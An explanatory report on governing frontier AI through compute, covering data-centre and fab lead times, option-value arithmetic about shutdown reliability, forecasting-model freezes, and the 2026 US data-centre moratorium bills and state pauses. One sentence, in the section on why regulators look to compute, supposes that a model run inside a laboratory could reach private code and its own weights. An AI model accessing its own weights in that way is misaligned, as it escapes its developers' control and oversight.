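# Limiting AI by restricting data centres and chip factories or by restricting how computing power is used

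## Limits on building computing capacity and limits on using it

AI developers need large amounts of computing power, or "compute", to create and run their models. Most of it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, needs the most compute. Governments that want to slow or steer frontier AI have therefore taken an interest in chips and data centres as well as software.

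Limits on AI computing power can restrict either capacity or operation. A capacity restriction limits how much compute anyone builds, for instance by halting data centres, chip factories or the supply of chips. An operating restriction leaves existing chips in place and limits what their owners may do with them. Examples include a pause on training new models and a compute allocation floor, which requires a company to give at least a minimum share of its compute to a named use, such as serving customers. In economic terms, operating restrictions apply to the stock of existing compute, while capacity restrictions apply to the flow, which is what companies add or retire in a given period. Both kinds need verification, so that an outside party can check whether companies comply.

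Limits on using computing capacity take effect and can be reversed much faster than limits on building it. An agency can order a pause in use in a day and lift it as quickly, whereas a data centre usually takes a year or more to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Which kind of limit suits a government better depends a good deal on whether it can rely on a later order to switch computers off.

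### From lithography machine to deployed model

The supply chain starts with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Chip factories, or fabs, buy these machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of the leading fabs, where it makes chips designed by Nvidia and other firms. Cloud companies then install the chips in data centres and rent them out. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI laboratories, own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI.

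*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) uses "data centre" to mean both the computer hardware and the infrastructure that supports it: power supply, cooling, networking, backup and security. It uses "compute cluster" only for a group of chips with high-bandwidth connections between them. Laboratories use such clusters for training, the computation that creates or improves a model. Training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the laboratory's software rewards success. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, either for customers or for use inside the laboratory.

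Each stage has a lead time, the time from the decision to build something to its first use. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), Epoch AI's Second and Ho estimated these times and the size of investment at which each stage starts to hold a laboratory back.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | close to none |
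| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing fab, including 12–18 months' wait for equipment | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The ranges are rough, and individual projects can fall well outside them. xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Meta expects its Hyperion site, at over 1.5 gigawatts, to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. Fab timelines depend heavily on permits. American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct, but federal environmental reviews averaged around four and a half years over roughly the same period. Second and Ho expect these reviews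 to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate.

The last stages are short. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip starts work one and a half to six months after Nvidia books the sale. A training run takes weeks or months, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) allows three months between a company's spending on a model and the model's release. Deployment needs no construction where the chips are already running.

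Restrictions take longer to have an effect the earlier they apply in the supply chain. A ban on new fabs changes little about the chips on sale for the next four years or so, because the fabs that would make them already exist. A ban on new data centres starts to limit capacity after a year or two, when the blocked buildings would have opened, unless it also stops sites under construction. An order restricting training has an immediate effect.

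### What can be undone

Whether the investment can be reversed, whether the rule can be reversed and whether the rule's effect can be reversed are three separate questions. People overlook this when they call data centres irreversible and rules reversible.

The investment is irreversible, or what economists call sunk, because the owner cannot recover the money. Pilz and Heim estimate that the supporting infrastructure of a 20-megawatt data centre costs $100–200 million, excluding chips. Second and Ho put the hardware alone for the second phase of Colossus at nearly $10 billion. An owner can close such a site, or sell it for whatever a buyer will then pay.

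An AI laboratory can commit money to computing capacity long before construction begins. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed publicly for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes its contracts. The company has leased chips from Broadcom for about $161.2 billion and can leave only in the event of default. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. It also has a deal with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) recounts an earlier Reuters report, based on a confidential prospectus, which found that about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned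 spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. An order to idle those chips would not stop most of the bills, so a restriction on use can be very expensive while it lasts, even if it is easy to lift.

A legislature can repeal a construction ban in a day, just as an agency can withdraw a training pause, but the ban's effects last longer. After a pause, a laboratory still has its chips, buildings and power contracts, and can start training again. A country that repeals a three-year construction ban has no new data centres from that period, and will need another year or more to complete the first large ones.

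*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives one estimate of how that gap would affect AI capabilities. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, counted in human working time. In the paper's theoretical model, growth in the time horizon slows in proportion to growth in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. The paper reports a roughly linear relation between the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of the time horizon within two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it for frontier models. If the proportion holds, a country that resumes building at its old rate stays behind the path it would otherwise have followed.

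A pause may leave an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up during a restriction and allows faster progress when it ends. Allowing development can also have permanent effects, because once a laboratory has trained a model and someone has taken copies outside it, no order can bring them back.

### Why regulators look to compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. It compares compute with the other things needed to build a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and gives compute the highest rating on four properties.

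- It is detectable. Frontier training needs thousands of chips in one place, with the power lines and cooling plant to match, and most such sites show up on satellite images.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. Data and algorithms copy at almost no cost: in the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
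- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Nobody has a comparable measure of research talent.
- Few firms make it. Sastry and colleagues give TSMC about 90% of the contract-manufacturing market for the finer chips in 2020, and Nvidia more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. ASML has the lithography machines to itself.

These properties support limits on building capacity more directly than limits on using it. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not which models run inside it or whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. The owner would have to monitor and report the workloads, which, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, raises privacy problems. Checking what has been built therefore requires much less cooperation from the owner than checking how it is used.

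The same authors also argue that rules on deployment alone would not protect against the most severe risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so regulators would struggle to find every copy. Thieves or spies can take a model that its developer never released, and some harms, such as the design of a new pathogen, spread far beyond the place where the model ran. The laboratory may even be the most dangerous place to run a model, because there it could reach private code and its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They conclude that governments must regulate development too, and that controlling compute is the most practical way to do so. This argument supports rules on training runs as much as rules on construction.

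Detection and exclusion have limits even for hardware. Sastry and colleagues mention underground sites, specialised models that need little compute, and steady improvements in algorithms and chips that reduce the compute a given capability requires. Smuggling is a more immediate problem. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI reads the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics cannot show what the shipments contained, but a few billion dollars' worth of hardware appears to have moved despite one of the most closely watched export regimes in the industry.

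### How laboratories divide their compute

The reach of an operating restriction depends on how compute is used. Compute is often divided into training and inference, but most of the training share goes to work that people don't usually mean by training a model. Research compute covers everything a laboratory uses to make better models: experiments, synthetic data, training runs for models it never releases, and the final training run for a model it does release.

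Denain and Wu estimated what share of research compute spending goes to that final run. They took total research spending from the listing documents of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and from earlier work on OpenAI. They then estimated the computation used to train each released model and converted it to dollars, using ranges for chip prices and for how busy the chips were. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain, and it drops to about 12% without that model's family. The final run's share of actual computation is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

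OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million, roughly 7% of the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI says the company spent on cloud computing in 2024. A rule that covered only these runs would have left about 93% of the company's compute spending unrestricted, including spending on all the experiments that make the next final run worthwhile.

The split of computing power between research and serving customers changes from year to year, and not in the same direction at every company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute went mostly to research in 2024 and was split about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's listing documents that serving customers took at most 44% of the company's compute spending in the first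 half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, when the total reached $8.95 billion. In the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use took at least 66%, and free public access accounted for the rest.

Internal use of a model can be both inference and research. When Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code for the next Claude, the computation is inference, but the company books it as research. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not publish how it divides it. According to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the company also schedules training around customers' peak hours, so some repurposing (moving chips, buildings, power or factory lines from one use to another) is already part of the daily routine.

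### Lead times as a brake of their own

Second and Ho argue that compute growth will slow even if governments don't restrict building, for two connected reasons. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to grow about tenfold at a time and see how much revenue the resulting product brings in before deciding on the next step. Each step also takes longer than the last, because a laboratory that has outgrown rented chips must buy its own, then build data centres for them, then pay for chip factories. Their best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, although later in the article they use eight months and say it could be four.

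OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. If the argument is right, the extra lead time at every step would delay this until around 2035.

The expected slowdown had not arrived by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November finding that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, faster than the rate that Second and Ho had expected to fall. Across the whole market, according to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown steadily since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than in 2023.

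Part of the explanation may be that returns came sooner than the argument assumed. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it was a year earlier, and investors who see such growth have little reason to wait for stronger evidence. The part of the argument about physical limits is harder to dismiss. The leading laboratories have so far been able to increase their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the top five together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Once their share can rise no further, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip factories' output allows, and the four- and five-year lead times will begin to constrain them.

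If growth in computing capacity slows anyway, a ban on building more would take away less than today's trend suggests. But longer lead times also mean that any capacity lost to the ban would take longer to replace, so a mistaken ban would be harder to correct.

### When waiting has value

In the 1970s, economists worked out how to treat irreversible choices. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered land that a society could either develop now, ruling out preservation later, or preserve for now and still develop later. If better information about the land's value is coming, developing now gives up the chance to act on it, and the decision should take that loss into account, even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*,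 showing that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will take the irreversible step too often. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm with an opportunity to invest holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by investing. A project can therefore be worth postponing even when its expected returns exceed its cost.

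The reasoning holds only if the choice is hard to undo and more information will come later. An example with invented numbers, which ignores construction costs, shows how it applies to computing power.

Suppose a government can allow a block of new capacity now or wait a year. The AI that this capacity makes possible has a 0.7 probability of being safe, and the government will learn within the year whether it is. Capacity built now yields 2 in the first year either way. If the AI is safe, the capacity yields another 10 later. If the AI is unsafe, the capacity does damage of 20, unless the government can shut it down, in which case it yields nothing more and does no damage. The probability that a shutdown order would work is *s*.

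- Building now is worth 2 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 × (1 − *s*), which comes to 3 + 6*s*.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the government then builds only if the answer is "safe".

Building now is better than waiting when 3 + 6*s* exceeds 7, that is, when *s* is above two thirds. Building now is worth 9 with a completely reliable shutdown order and 3 with no shutdown order, compared with 7 for waiting.

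Building now gains one year's yield, 2, but risks an expected damage of 6 that only the shutdown order can prevent, so the order must work at least two thirds of the time for building now to be as good as waiting. If the damage were 200 instead of 20, the order would have to work about 97% of the time. If the chance of an unsafe result were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the expected damage would be only 2, and building now would be at least as good as waiting even without a shutdown order. People who disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is will therefore disagree about construction even if they trust the regulator equally. A construction cost raises the threshold, because a government that waits avoids the expense if the result is unsafe. At a cost of 2, the threshold rises to about 77%.

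Opponents of capacity restrictions can challenge two of the example's assumptions. The first is that waiting loses only a year's yield. If suppliers leave and permits lapse during the wait, the restart is slower. If that reduces the later yield by a further 2, waiting is worth 5.6, and building now is better once *s* exceeds 43%. The second assumption, which is the weaker one, is that the government learns about safety whether or not anyone builds. If researchers can learn about it only by running larger models on the new capacity, the government learns nothing by waiting a year. It then faces the same gamble with one year's yield gone, so building now is better at every value of *s*. The real situation is presumably between these two cases, since some safety research needs the largest models and much of it can use existing compute.

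If a government expects to learn something by waiting, its case for restricting computing capacity is stronger the less it trusts restrictions on how that capacity is used. If an order to stop training or shut down a model would reliably work, the government can let companies build and issue the order only if needed.

Governments can build some of that trust. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI work on demand. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, and they favour an eventual worldwide halt. They leave open which compute a government would need to monitor after a halt and how it could monitor even the compute it knows about. Sastry and colleagues, who take no common position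 on a halt, describe hardware that would let regulators disable chips remotely and schemes under which several parties must approve a risky training run, but they warn that some of the mechanisms they survey still need fundamental research. On that evidence, a careful government in the mid-2020s would have put *s* well below certainty. Later investment in a working Off Switch would raise *s*, which in the arithmetic above weakens the case for a ban on building.

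## A freeze on compute growth in a forecasting model

Forecasters can estimate the effect of a capacity restriction by stopping compute growth in a model of AI progress and checking how much later each milestone arrives. One of the developers of the AI Futures Model tried this in early 2026, during an online discussion of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to ban new data centres. The plan became a bill on 25 March (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*).

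The model comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two of the milestones that the model forecasts. "Automated Coder" is the full automation of coding, which the group considers reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

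### Freezes in 2027 and 2029

The developer used parameter values from a colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, and stopped the growth of both training compute and experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas.

| Growth in compute | Full automation of coding | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| continues | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
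| stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

With the 2027 freeze, full automation of coding takes about four times as long, counted from the start of the freeze. With the 2029 freeze, it takes 2.2 years instead of 1.2. The later freeze has most of its effect after coding is automated, with superintelligence arriving around 2035 instead of 2031. The developer thought the model slightly understated this delay because it leaves out AI's contribution to hardware research.

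Both runs assume that growth stops on a given day. Because data centres take time to build, a construction ban passed in late 2026 would probably stop growth sometime between the two dates.

### Why the effect starts at zero

The developer explains that a freeze stops laboratories from adding compute but leaves them with what they already have. On the first day of a freeze, a laboratory can run as many experiments as it could the day before. It falls behind only over time, as it goes without the chips it would otherwise have added.

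*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is not the only work to rest on this idea. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses an equation that economists apply to research in general:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *E* is experiment compute, and λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, but better algorithms make the next improvement harder to find. If *E* stops growing, *A* improves as fast as before at first, then more and more slowly as the easier ideas run out.

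To explain the fourfold slowdown, the developer worked through a simplified version of the model by hand.

1. Drawing on interviews and surveys, the team assumes that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort, meaning the combined contribution of experiments and staff to progress. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year, and the team expected this to slow to twofold by 2030. A threefold increase multiplies research effort by 2.5^(log₁₀ 3), or about 1.55, and a twofold increase by about 1.3.
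2. The team estimates that a hundred times as much coding labour doubles research effort. The developer raised this to a tripling to allow for other research staff. Human labour was growing about twofold a year, slowing to 1.5-fold, which multiplies research effort by 1.1 to 1.2 each year.
3. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms give their shares of growth. With middling values of 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labour, compute accounts for log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15), or about 70%.
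4. A freeze therefore leaves research effort growing at 30% of its former rate. The growth rate of software efficiency eventually falls to 30% as well, but the developer estimated that it would average about half its normal value over the first twelve years.
5. Training compute has also stopped growing. If larger training runs normally supply about half of overall progress, losing them and half of software progress leaves a quarter, hence the fourfold slowdown.

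The fourth step can be checked with an equation of the form above. With these growth rates and steady progress before the freeze, the equation implies that software progress falls to 76% of its old rate after one year, 55% after three and 34% after twelve. The average over the twelve years is just under half the old rate.

The shortcut works less well for the 2029 freeze, implying a nearly threefold slowdown when the full model gives less than twofold. The developer had left automation out of the shortcut, expecting its other omissions to offset this one in the 2027 case. By 2029, AI would presumably be doing much more of the research, which would make up for some of the missing compute.

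The speed of adjustment depends on how fast the inputs to research are growing. A complete freeze removes most of that growth, so the adjustment takes years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats the adjustment as taking months because it considers slowdowns in which the inputs still grow quickly.

### Estimates from interviews and surveys

The figure of 2.5 is based on what people expect would happen if a laboratory's experiment compute changed tenfold while everything else stayed the same. The 70% share is not very sensitive to this figure. If the true figure were 1.5, compute would still account for about 55% of growth in research effort, and if it were 5, compute would account for a little over 80%.

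Interviews are weaker evidence on whether the relationship would hold through a long freeze. Researchers have worked with somewhat more or fewer chips, but none has worked at a frontier laboratory whose compute stayed flat for twelve years. The hand calculation assumes that a given percentage increase in labour always produces the same percentage increase in research effort. In the full model, coding labour alone can multiply research effort by at most about 15, however much of it a laboratory has. The 90% interval for this limit is 2 to 201.

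A model built on such inputs can show what a set of beliefs implies. Anyone who accepts its basic structure should expect a freeze to have little effect at first, and an earlier freeze to delay coding automation more. The dates are much less reliable. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. If coding is fully automated by then, a freeze in 2029 would be too late to delay it.

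### Does algorithmic progress need growing compute?

If laboratories could replace missing experiments with more or better thinking, a freeze would do much less than the model suggests. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace compute. Labour can largely make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute holds research back however much labour there is. The hand calculation sets it to exactly 1.

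Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first version gave 2.58, which implies that labour readily replaces compute. Their second version measured compute by the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models, and it gave −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

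The data are not enough to show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Any change in that ratio over time would distort the results, especially the second.

The second result also supports a freeze less than it seems to. If algorithmic progress depends mainly on large experiments, it depends on how many can be run, which is determined by experiment compute relative to the size of frontier models. Freezing both would keep this number constant, as would growing both at the same rate. Algorithmic progress would then continue much as before, and the freeze would work mainly by preventing larger training runs. However, it would also stop a laboratory from speeding up research with AI labour alone, which matters once coding has been automated.

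AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists inference compute as a possible bottleneck, because if model quality and inference compute are strong complements, slow growth in inference compute reduces what better models contribute to research. The AI Futures runs froze only training and experiment compute. A ban on data centres would also limit inference, so it could slow the climb to superintelligence more than the freeze did in those runs.

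The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so the paper can't serve as independent evidence here. The model uses OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. If its assumption is roughly right, AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80% reliability would be seven years. In a variant with human labour as a second input, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, a complete freeze on compute growth would eventually cut it by about 90%.

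#### Where past gains came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead examines which algorithms produced past gains. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this estimate by removing one innovation at a time from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same score. Together, the changes they tested gave only a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, the LSTM, while multiplying the individual gains would have suggested 21.7-fold.

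They then trained models of different sizes and found that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, grew with compute. Extrapolating to a typical notable model of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers produced a 352-fold gain. A better division of compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplied that gain by 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

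On this account, much apparently steady algorithmic progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress and could also hide new ideas whose benefits appear only in large models. However, they extrapolate a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, and small errors in the measured trend change the result a good deal. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from test scores, assumes in its core method that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but acknowledges that this may be wrong.

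#### How much compute inventors used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is less favourable to restrictions on compute, although Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports a halt. He catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, although testing them could require many chips.

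Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished work of the leading laboratories. They also give a minor adjustment the same weight as a new architecture. The Transformer, the source of the largest gain in the Gundlach study, took little compute to invent, as its developers trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. However, most of its benefit came from using it at scale.

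A freeze would be far looser than Barnett's caps, because laboratories would keep all their existing chips. He found that the hardware used for new innovations was growing about 2.1-fold a year, and projected a median of around 1,000 H100s in 2028. If that trend continued, the median would reach 100,000 only around 2034. So for several years, a freeze would mainly limit how many ideas a large laboratory could test at once, rather than prevent it from testing a typical idea. Testing fewer ideas would still hinder progress, since most experiments fail, but the strongest claims about dependence on compute are hard to accept if laboratories could still test typical ideas.

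### Existing chips and cheaper algorithms

One participant in the discussion argued that the world already had enough chips for vastly superhuman, though uneven, AI, and that ending all processor production would make it take only 1.3 to 3 times as long to arrive. The slowdown in reaching full coding automation in the 2029 AI Futures run falls within that range, and the developer expected superintelligence to arrive in both runs despite the freeze, so the dispute is mostly about how long it would take with existing chips.

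Other participants worried that scarcity would push researchers towards better algorithms or alternatives to today's language models. The reply was that researchers already choose the work that gives the fastest results with the chips they have. With fewer chips, they would get more from each one but still make slower progress, and most alternative approaches would need the same chips.

A more serious objection is that better algorithms will eventually allow a single machine to do what now takes a data centre. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even strict hardware controls would not stop progress, because some improvements work at low levels of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. If that continued until one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model,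 regulating AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

Defenders of a freeze replied that running a known method on little hardware is much easier than discovering it with so little. Someone who already knew how to build superintelligence might fit it into one data centre after ten years of study, but discovering how to build it could require models too large for one data centre. Compute requirements might also fall more slowly during a freeze, since laboratories achieved the past rates while their compute was growing rapidly.

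The time gained by a freeze depends heavily on the starting rate of software progress. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need only one after about ten and a half years. If a freeze slowed software progress as in the hand calculation above, this would take about 27 years. With a starting rate of sixtyfold a year, the same freeze would increase the time from just under three years to a little over four.

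## The American bills to stop data-centre construction

Stopping compute growth in the United States would take an act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced such a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, on 25 March 2026, and Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day as S. 4214. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. The House bill had nine Democratic cosponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

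Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. By then New York, Texas and at least a hundred cities and counties had acted on their own, mostly by imposing narrower pauses.

### What the bill would stop

The bill is wider than its well-known 20-megawatt threshold suggests. Under the text in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a facility counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

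- its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size; or
- it can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or has liquid cooling that reaches individual components.

The bill does not define "at scale". The ban covers a site above 20 megawatts if it has either the dense racks or the liquid cooling, even if it runs no AI. A large cloud data centre that hosts bank records in dense racks would therefore be covered. Connected sites with a common owner count as one, so a company could not avoid the ban by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt pieces.

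From the day the bill became law, construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed". The words "or proceed" mean that the ban would also stop work on sites that builders have already started. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, mentions only new projects, so a reader might wrongly think that half-finished sites are exempt.

The ban on upgrades could matter as much as the ban on building. The bill doesn't define "upgrade", but its definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones might count. Owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If regulators forbade all replacement, the amount of working compute would shrink during a long moratorium.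 If they allowed only like-for-like replacement, it would stay about the same. If they allowed faster chips, compute would keep growing inside existing buildings.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for large-scale AI work to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium in the United States. A country that only froze construction would still face the ban. Few if any countries have the full set of laws, so the ban would initially cover allies as well as rivals, making it much broader than export controls aimed at particular countries.

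To enforce the bill, the Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no fine for building in breach of the ban. The department would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's water, energy, emissions, noise, jobs and finances. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or what the owner uses them for, the two facts that someone worried about frontier AI would most want to know.

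### What would lift it

The moratorium would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions, and one of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. The conditions fall into three groups.

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
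- The economic gains must reach workers, through policies that prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public.
- Any data centre built or upgraded afterwards must not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It must create union jobs and receive no subsidy, and the affected communities must have the power to reject it.

Some of these conditions are nearly impossible to meet if read literally, since almost any large building does some harm to the environment. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them, because no Congress can bind the next. The list works as a negotiating position, with construction held back until the other side agrees.

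Requiring approval before release is an operating restriction, so the bill limits building in order to obtain a limit on use. The limit on use is fairly weak, because a laboratory could still train a model and run it internally without approval.

### The state and local record

| Place | What the measure stops | Smallest site covered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | permits, until November 2027 | 20 megawatts | vetoed in spring 2026 |
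| New York | state environmental permits, for up to a year | 50 megawatts | ordered on 14 July; can run until July 2027 |
| Texas | grid approvals, then environmental permits | 75 megawatts for grid approvals | governor-elect promises a formal moratorium |
| New Mexico | new large-scale projects, perhaps for 18 months | not settled | governor-elect promises an order on her first day |

Maine nearly enacted the first statewide moratorium. Both chambers of its legislature passed a bill, and Governor Janet Mills supported the idea but wanted exemptions for some projects in progress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026). A developer with a project in the town of Jay complained that he had been caught in a "dragnet". Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data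 center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

On 4 June, New York's legislature passed a bill to halt permits for data centres above 20 megawatts for one year. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. According to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*, she instead issued a narrower executive order, which created the first statewide moratorium. The order covers only state environmental permits and sites of at least 50 megawatts. It directs the state's environmental agency to work out what permanent rules are needed.

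New York had few planned data centres for its pause to stop. In February 2026, the state had 148 operating data centres but only six planned, compared with 170 planned in Texas and 287 in Virginia, according to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026). At least 1,500 were in development nationally.

The Texas pause therefore matters much more for compute. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused grid approvals for large data centres in August and environmental permits in September, according to Lacalle's *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift* (2026), an opinion column against moratoriums. Lacalle claims that this put almost 20% of the American pipeline at risk of delay. Texas has about 11% of the total by number of sites, according to Pew Research Center's figures. Both figures could be right if Texan projects are unusually large, but Lacalle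 gives no source, and a project at risk of delay may still open on time. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship in November, wants construction to stop until the state has passed laws to protect residents, according to *После выборов регулирование дата-центров в США стало политикой штатов* in the Russian-language outlet The Insider.

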